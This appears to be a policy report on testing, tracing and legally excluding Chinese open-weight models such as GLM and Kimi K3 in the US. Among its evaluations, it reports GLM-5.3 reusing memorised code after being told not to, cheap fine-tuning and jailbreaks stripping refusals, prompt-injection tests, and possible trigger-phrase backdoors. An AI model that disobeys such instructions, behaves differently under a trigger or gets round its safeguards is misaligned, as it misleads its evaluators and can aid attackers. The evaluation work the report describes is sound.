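The often-quoted figure that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face doesn't measure American use. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, traces it to Hugging Face's spring report, which covers the whole platform. The figure is also a poor guide to the use of large models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%, according to 腾讯科技. Downloads of the full-size GLM fall within that 1%.

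### What the House committees found

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen had opened the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and extended it to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three provided documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and did not set out to measure use across the economy.

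Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash said its engineers had tried models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. One, embedded in a larger system, would take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

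Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. The committees give this as the main reason use is hard to trace. There is no invoice, customs record or licence for an investigator to request, and only the company's own computing bill shows that it is running something. The committees learned the details of these two cases by asking the companies.

Cursor is a harder case because the Chinese model was inside an American product. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Beijing company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Anysphere disclosed this only after the release. The committees found that the public learned of it from an independent developer who had identified the base model. Until then, a company using Cursor could have attested in good faith that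 it used no Chinese models.

The chairmen compare this with the equipment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which American carriers could at least find and remove. A model can pass through several companies and get a new name at each step. The committees' recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and their origins, which would let honest suppliers pass on what they know. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubts that businesses will take such care unprompted. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies under cost pressure "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues". If he is right, the list would need to carry penalties, like the attestation.

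### Models built on GLM

A registry entry for GLM-5.3 would be of limited use if nobody could tell which other models came from it. An investigator who has the weights of both GLM-5.3 and a suspected derivative can usually tell. An exact copy has the same fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents. Fine-tuning normally changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its parent than a separately trained model does. Someone who wanted to hide the connection could rearrange the model's internal units, which changes the file but not the model's answers, but a careful comparison can account for that.

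The task is harder when a company sells access to a model and keeps the weights private. Outsiders can compare the model's answers to unusual prompts with GLM's, or check whether it divides text into tokens in the same way. These tests may provide good clues but often not proof, so the regulator would need the power to demand weights and training records from American companies. The licence is little help because the MIT terms require the original copyright notice only when someone distributes a copy. A company that only sells access doesn't distribute one, so it doesn't have to mention Z.ai.

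Some of the derivatives come from large American companies. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), citing a Hugging Face survey, reported that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, while others were only compressed or converted to suit particular chips. A rule for foreign models would therefore affect many models with American names.

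Thomas's attestation implies that clearance passes to an altered version as long as the deployer has not made it more dangerous. That is sensible for small changes, since nobody could test every derivative. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网. But the attestation relies on deployers knowing what their changes did. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company could sign honestly and still be wrong. Congress would have to choose between punishing only companies that knew their attestation was false and requiring a safety check before anyone signs.

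A registry could treat different alterations as follows:

| Alteration | Evidence of the parent model | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy with a new name | Identical file fingerprint | Clearance passes automatically |
| Quantised version | Weights match apart from rounding | Clearance passes after one check of each common version |
| Fine-tuned version | Weights remain close to the parent's | Attestation, plus a short safety test if many people use it |
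| Extensive further training | Same design, weights further apart | Full test as a new model |

It is hard to decide when further training is extensive. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is easy to apply, but it wouldn't cover the most worrying changes. The House committees cited an assessment of Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, in which an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That sum is a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model. A rule would need to be based on the purpose of the training and the model's behavior afterwards, as well as the computing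 power used.

Because removing the safeguards is so cheap, the result of the original test may depend on whether the supervising agency judges GLM-5.3 with or without them. If the agency tested the model without safeguards, it might fail because of its hacking ability, and then companies like Airbnb could not use it even for customer support. If the agency tested the model as published, it could pass, but anyone with a few thousand dollars could remove the safeguards on which the decision was based. Testing the model as published fits the attestation better, because the deployer promises to leave the safeguards in place, but it offers no protection against people who never sign an attestation.

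Thomas would charge whoever submits the repaired model for the retest. Z.ai might pay if it cared enough about American customers. Otherwise a host would have to, and once the repaired version was on the registry, every other host could offer it without paying for a test. Each host would therefore have a reason to wait for another to go first. The agency could avoid this by splitting the bill among all the hosts that later offer the model, or by paying for one retest from the levy. It seems fair for a company that fine-tunes a model for its own product to pay, though a fixed fee would burden a start-up much more than it would Airbnb.

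### How much business use accounts for

Thomas defends the gaps in his scheme by arguing that business use "accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk", but he gives no figures for either claim.

The claim about volume is probably right for large models. A single company like Airbnb generates hundreds of thousands of requests a day, and few individuals own a machine that can hold the full-size GLM. The available data can't confirm the claim, because no survey compares business and private use of Chinese models and nobody counts what people run at home. The many downloads of very small models suggest that private use is common, but a frontier rule would exempt those models.

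Business use may also carry much of the risk, depending on the kind of harm. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Insecure code from one software company could affect thousands of customers, and a registry that tested models for this behavior could prevent much of the damage. The same is true of ordinary failures in systems that banks or hospitals depend on.

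Deliberate attacks are different because a single capable user can do great harm with little traffic. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Such an attacker would not consult a registry or sign an attestation, and may never use an American host. Restrictions on hosts would still hinder less skilled criminals, who may not be able to set up a large model themselves, and hosts can watch for suspicious requests. But these benefits shrink as better models run on cheaper machines. Mozilla estimates that open models match the abilities of the best closed ones after about four months.

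## Testing a foreign model without its developer's help

An American agency can test an open-weight GLM model without Z.ai's cooperation by downloading the weights and running them on its own machines. Both the MIT licence and the GLM-5.3 licence allow this. But the agency can normally start only after the release, and the download includes no record of how Z.ai made the model.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

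For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, without using Z.ai's API. It chose the compact version of the model because that seemed to be the one Z.ai serves to its own customers. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced the scores.

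CAISI then ran nine ability tests and compared GLM-5.2 with leading American models and with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The American models included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has released only to selected organisations. Seven of the tests gave these scores, in percent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
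| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
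| GPQA Diamond | Answer expert science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as the American models in mathematics but was well behind them in hacking and on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on the questions. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its own software test CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, a gap that a regulator relying on the developer's scores would have missed.

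CAISI also combines its results into a single measure of ability using item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 15 tests. On its published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A separate calculation for cyber tasks put it level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

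The results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) tended to make its answers less detailed. But the model never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

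CAISI separately tested whether an attacker could take control of GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of 31 public attacks worked. When an automated system kept devising new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

The office left the model's refusal training in place throughout, and it describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Because it had the weights on its own servers, it could also have tested a version without that training. With a closed model, it would need the developer to provide such a version.

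### Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was harder to test. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it together and released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Because of the model's hosting setup, they ran only some of their cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, and the estimate has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

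Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious result on the benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20.

The agencies also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this success does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

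AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* converts such scores into a lag in months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, at four levels of difficulty ranging from technically minded beginner to expert with over ten years' experience. It then looked for earlier closed models with about the same success rate and compared release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, over ten runs, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

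AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the results from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

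This estimate is useful to an American regulator even if Z.ai never answers its letters, because the regulator can test the leading closed models to learn roughly what open models will be able to do about half a year later. AISI was careful not to predict that open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came out four months after that jump. In an analysis for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) count it among the models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview.

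### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai used the two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights for its own safety review. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying open weights (Baptista and Chen, Reuters).

It is hard to establish who did the testing. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists partners from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and from security firms and labs including Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent Xuanwu Lab and DarkNavy, but it describes them looking for flaws in other people's software. According to 第一财经, Z.ai and more than ten security teams had been doing this since GLM-5.2 and had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. noze read Z.ai's public register on 18 August and found that one company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56%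 of the findings. Only 53 findings were public, and the other 2,383 were still under embargo.

These findings are good evidence that GLM models can help defenders find flaws, but not that GLM-5.3 refuses requests from criminals. The extra two weeks were supposed to address such misuse. Z.ai's model card contains no results from the safety evaluation, although it explains in detail how the company measured hacking scores. An American regulator could not have used this review in place of its own test, because it would not have known what the partners tried or what Z.ai changed in response.

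The weights came out on schedule or slightly early. noze dates their publication to 25 August, but IT之家 reported that Z.ai announced the release on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. noze checked Hugging Face on 2 September, so the earlier date may be when Z.ai uploaded the files rather than when the public could first download them. The delay covered only the main model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash while still withholding those of the larger model.

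In comments reported by Reuters, Z.ai said little about how its protections would work after the release. It said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. The refusal training comes with the weights, but the screening, monitoring and identity checks run on Z.ai's own service, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

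That training did not hold up well in outside tests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and these techniques all failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison. However, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the released model also refused none of the 13 simulated attacks, based on real incidents, in tests by the security research firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's strongest result so far for an open-weight model.

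CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Different results from the same test

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government IT agency, also tested GLM-5.3, but its first attempt went wrong. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points per task, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, below its predecessor's 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

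The testers found from the logs that the model had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not earn any points on them. They changed three settings, which mainly affected whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, nearly fourteen times its first score. The institute could not determine how much each change had contributed.

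These are the published ExploitBench results for both models, converted to percentages:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 24% | – |
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |

Apart from the failed run, the results are fairly close. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is higher at least partly because it took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers allowed one. But a regulator that accepted the first Japanese score would have cleared a model with serious hacking ability. A cooperative developer could have pointed out the wrong settings in an afternoon. Without that help, a regulator has to check its setup against the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and that check is weaker if those scores are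 few or inflated.

In the corrected test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks. DeepLearning.AI's article had cited Kimi K3's failure to do so on any task as a sign that alarm over open models might be exaggerated. The Japanese result weakens that argument, though the test uses known flaws in one part of a browser, without a real browser's other protections.

Computing costs are not a major obstacle to tests like these. The institute estimated the cost of running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks at $679, for about 74 hours of recorded runtime. AISI put the cost of a single run of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones at $46, compared with about $85 for the comparable Opus models. Finding staff who can design private tests and notice a faulty result is probably harder than paying for the computing.

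### What tests after release miss

CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results on 17 July, 31 days after the weights came out. By the time the GLM-5.3 assessment appeared, users had already downloaded that model tens of thousands of times. If CAISI had found a serious danger, neither it nor Z.ai could have recalled those copies. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

Even a late test could determine whether a model enters the proposed registry of cleared models, and defenders can use the results to learn what to prepare for. Japan's institute suggests that companies use such results when choosing which software flaws to fix first, although it has not tested whether this improves their choices.

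The results also go out of date quickly. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported that advanced attack-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, although the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month. By the end of October, its new test had produced a very different result.

Outside testers also don't know what a model saw in training. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered. Sometimes the model got an early clue by comparing the altered code with the original, and sometimes its memory only confirmed what it had already found. Irregular then forbade the model to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did so anyway. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using what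 it remembers. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, because it tests models on public flaws that they may have read about in training.

With Z.ai's training data, a regulator could check which test material the model had already seen. Without the data, it can use private tests, which the model is less likely to have seen. The training data could also show signs that someone had trained the model to behave differently when a particular phrase appears. This is very hard to detect from the model's answers alone, and keeping the tests private does little to help.

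CAISI saw only the version of the model that Z.ai chose to publish, and the company's internal records would show things that no test of that version can. Z.ai writes on the model card that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. Its engineers could presumably see this happening from one version to the next. An inspector with access to those versions could have asked why Z.ai continued, what warning signs it had planned to watch for, and whether it expected a similar jump in GLM-5.4.

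Finally, an assessment covers the model only as the testers ran it. Others can later give it better tools or more attempts, or remove most of its refusals for a few thousand dollars. The Japanese institute therefore warns against concluding that an open-weight model lacks an ability just because it did not appear in one test. A regulator can partly allow for this by testing a version without safeguards and giving it good tools, which would show more of what a determined user could achieve. The regulator still couldn't foresee what people will add to the model in the following year.

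### Closed foreign models

If Z.ai kept its weights private, an American agency could buy access to the model like any other customer, but it would have to send its test questions to the company's servers. That rules out the classified cyber tests under the executive order, because no security agency would send those to Beijing. Even an unclassified private test such as PortBench could lose its value if the developer saved the questions and trained on them.

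The developer would also control the conditions of the test. It could recognise the agency's account and close it, or quietly serve it a more cautious version of the model. The agency would see the model only behind the filters that ordinary customers face, so it might conclude that the model can't do something when a filter is blocking it. CAISI tested the capabilities of closed American models using versions with these outer safeguards switched off, but a foreign developer would have to agree to provide such a version.

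GLM-5.4 has been in this position since its launch. CAISI can buy access through Z.ai's API, but Mistral also hosts the model and so must have a copy of the weights. CAISI could ask Mistral for a private test, which would be better because none of the questions would reach Z.ai. Mistral would have to agree, and its contract with Z.ai might forbid the test.

A thorough test of a closed model that no other company hosts requires the developer's consent, as does almost any test before release. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without needing permission from anyone in China, but an American rule that made Z.ai more reluctant to publish weights could leave CAISI unable to do the same with later models.

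## Shutting a foreign model out of the American market

CAISI can test a published GLM model without Z.ai's consent, but the result matters little if a developer faces no penalty for failing the test or ignoring it. Z.ai probably wouldn't pay a fine, so the remaining penalty is to bar the model from the American market until it passes. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes this for all highly capable models, including American ones. The regulator could also withdraw a model if later testing revealed a flaw that the first test missed.

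Congress has not passed such a rule, so officials who want to keep out a Chinese model have to use powers that lawmakers created for other purposes.

| Tool | What it can forbid | Who must obey | Use on AI models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending American goods or technology to a named party without a licence | Exporters | Zhipu, since January 2025 |
| Rules on foreign information technology | Buying, hosting or using technology from a foreign adversary | People and companies in the United States | Draft rules only |
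| Emergency economic powers | Payments to a named party and dealings in its property | Americans everywhere | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Trade-commission exclusion order | Importing goods that infringe American rights | Importers | None known |
| Procurement ban | Government purchases and use by contractors | Agencies and contractors | DeepSeek, on many government systems |
| Official warning | Nothing | Nobody | Advisory of September 2026, which names Z.ai |

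### The Entity List and Zhipu

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) names ten companies in the group, including subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The department said they had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. A listed company can't receive American goods or technology without a licence, which the department generally denies, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. Zhipu replied that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*.

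The list controls what Americans send to Zhipu. Downloading a GLM model's weights only involves receiving a file, so it requires no licence. Paying Zhipu isn't an export either, which is why AWS can share its GLM-5.3 revenue with the company despite the listing. Zhipu released every GLM-5 model after it was listed, and Americans use them freely. This casts doubt on the claim in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that listing more Chinese labs "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

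Using Z.ai's own service is legally riskier for Americans than downloading the model. Unpublished software counts as an item under American export rules, so on a strict reading, a programmer who sends a company's private code to Z.ai's API is exporting it to a listed party. A cloud company could also be exporting to a listed party if it hands over unpublished technical details during the security review that the GLM-5.3 licence requires. The Commerce Department has apparently not pursued anyone for doing either.

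A listing can also lead a company to drop a supplier it could legally keep, because its lawyers are nervous. But the department has recently used the list sparingly. It made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, and none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* reported that the White House held back a listing of DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China.

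### Rules on foreign information technology

The Commerce Department's programme for information and communications technology and services (ICTS) is a better fit. A 2019 executive order lets the department prohibit, or attach conditions to, transactions in technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. "Transaction" includes installing and using the technology as well as buying it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that Commerce could use the programme to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or routing requests to Chinese APIs, and gives two precedents.

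In June 2024 Commerce banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States, but did not punish people who kept using it. Russian law can force a company to help the intelligence services, and antivirus software has deep access to the computer it protects, so the department considered the risk unacceptable however well the product worked. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 keep working without any further contact with Z.ai. A similar order would therefore end Z.ai's API sales and its contract with AWS but leave those copies as useful as before.

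The second precedent is the January 2025 rule on connected vehicles, which bans a whole category of technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction and requires carmakers to declare that their vehicles comply. The rule exempts most open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own product and kept the changes private. An AI rule with a similar exemption might allow the published GLM weights but ban private adaptations like the ones Airbnb runs.

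*Test, Standardize, Restrict* would use test results to decide which Chinese models to restrict and for which purposes. Commerce could go further and ban all capable Chinese models except those that pass, which would make testing mandatory for them without a new statute. But the rule could not cover a French or American developer, because the programme applies only to foreign adversaries. Hassabis's plan, which applies regardless of country of origin, would still need legislation from Congress.

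### Sanctions under emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat, then freeze property and forbid transactions. If the Treasury imposed full sanctions on Z.ai, Americans could not buy its subscriptions and Amazon would have to stop paying it. Many foreign banks would probably refuse its business for fear of losing access to dollars. Full sanctions would hurt a company that wants foreign revenue far more than the Entity List would.

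Freely downloadable weights are harder to sanction. The government would have to argue that a copy on an American server is property in which Z.ai still has an interest. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument about Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. The Treasury had sanctioned the service's software, including programs that nobody could alter or withdraw, and the court held that those programs were not property under the act. Z.ai can't alter or withdraw downloaded copies of GLM either, but it keeps the copyright, which gives the government a better argument than it had against Tornado Cash.

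Sanctions become more effective when a developer attaches commercial conditions to its weights. An American host can offer GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence without contacting Z.ai. Kimi K3's licence, by contrast, requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Treasury could forbid that agreement much more easily than it could stop a download.

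Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill in April 2026 that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and to consider imposing emergency sanctions on them and adding them to the Entity List, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The penalties would be for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, so a developer would not face them for refusing a safety test.

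### The trade commission and government purchasing

The International Trade Commission, a federal agency that investigates unfair imports, can order customs officers to stop goods that infringe American patents, copyrights or trade secrets. *Regulate, Don't Ban* recommends that American AI companies take their complaints about distillation to the commission, which it describes as "fully empowered" to exclude infringing items. That power probably doesn't cover downloads. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), an appeals court held that the commission has power only over physical articles. The case concerned digital models of teeth that a company in Pakistan had sent to Texas over the internet. The commission might be able to stop a shipment of servers with GLM already installed, but only for infringement, not for failing a safety test.

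The government has much more freedom in what it buys. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign contracts with companies on its list of Chinese military companies. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) counts nearly 200 entities on the list, and Fortune (2026) named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as the prominent AI companies among them. But a contractor who downloads free weights has no contract with the developer, so a ban on contracts doesn't cover this use. Bans on use work better, like those that Texas and several federal agencies applied from early 2025 to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

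Government purchasing rules can also spread a test that began as voluntary. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cannot issue binding standards, but its guide to protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that a standard for AI models could become a contract condition in the same way. Cloud companies that sell to the government would then have a reason to drop an untested GLM model, though companies without government customers could ignore the standard.

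### The exemption for informational materials

The Berman Amendment, an exception to IEEPA, bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added the exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds, and the list is not exhaustive.

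This exception helped defeat President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. He had issued emergency orders against TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, and the messaging app WeChat. Judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the TikTok restrictions because people use the app to share videos, pictures and other informational materials, which the restrictions would have regulated at least indirectly. A judge in California blocked the WeChat restrictions mainly on First Amendment grounds, since many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. President Biden withdrew both orders in 2021, before an appeals court decided how far the exception goes.

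No court has ruled on whether the exception covers model weights. A developer publishes weights to the whole world, as an author publishes a book, and the exception applies regardless of format. But people run weights to get work done rather than read them, which makes them more like a tool. The TikTok cases concerned messages between people, so a judge could accept those rulings and still decide that the exception doesn't cover GLM.

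Treasury's sanctions rules exempt materials that already exist but not those made to order. The GLM-5.2 weights were complete before any American downloaded them, whereas Z.ai's API produces each answer after the customer asks for it. The exception might therefore protect the download, which is already the hardest thing to control, and leave the paid service open to sanctions.

In a June 2026 lawsuit, Legion Legaltech is challenging the order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5, an American model. It argues, among other things, that the model is informational material. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this arguable. But the government based the order on export-control law, which lacks the Berman Amendment's exemption for such material, so the judge may never need to decide whether the model qualifies.

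The ICTS programme also relies on IEEPA, so the exception limits both of the government's broadest tools against Chinese models. Congress can avoid the exception by passing a separate statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

### The First Amendment

A new statute would still have to respect the First Amendment. Z.ai could not rely on it for what it publishes from Beijing, because foreign organisations have no First Amendment rights abroad, but Hugging Face and American users could. In 1965, in a case involving a Chinese magazine, the *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing.

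It is unclear whether weights count as speech. Courts that protected source code around 2000 reasoned that programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Weights come out of an automated process, and no human can read them as programmers read code. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also regard restrictions on releasing open models as a form of prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which courts rarely accept. If judges treated weights as speech, a compulsory test before release could look much like requiring a licence to publish.

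The most relevant recent case is *TikTok v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2025. A 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and asked whether it served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. The justices unanimously upheld the law because it would stop China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, but they stressed that the ruling was narrow. Trump then put off enforcing the law until a joint venture with new investors took over the American app in January 2026, so even a valid exclusion law depends on the president being willing to enforce it.

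The reasoning in *TikTok v. Garland* applies to Z.ai's own website and API, because Americans' prompts go to a company that Chinese law can compel to hand them over. When GLM runs on an American server, no data goes to China, so the government would need a different interest to justify exclusion, such as preventing cyberattacks. A court would surely accept that this interest is important, but would ask whether exclusion prevents attacks when anyone can download the same model from a Chinese site. The law would be easier to defend if it addressed risks to the companies using the model, such as insecure code or hidden weaknesses.

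Whether a test is legally defensible also depends on what it measures. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" among the measurable risks, because Chinese models repeat Beijing's account of the Tiananmen Square massacre and its territorial claims. That creates little legal difficulty in a voluntary standard. But a law that excluded a model for its political answers would punish a viewpoint, and would probably be struck down if courts treated the model's output as speech. A compulsory test is easier to defend if it leaves out politics and covers dangers in areas such as hacking and biology.

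### The fight over a ban in 2026

The administration had considered most of these tools before. Besides listing Chinese labs and drafting supply-chain rules, officials in 2025 weighed an intelligence warning and an executive order. The order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. According to Axios, officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these efforts. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the summer of 2026.

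*Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 15 July that talk of White House action had been circulating for weeks. The talk became more serious after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the next day, with performance close to that of American models at a much lower price. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He also defended ordinary distillation and open models, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened companies that steal American technology with "sanctions and Entity List designations" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Moonshot denied the accusation, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had probably come out too late to help train Kimi K3.

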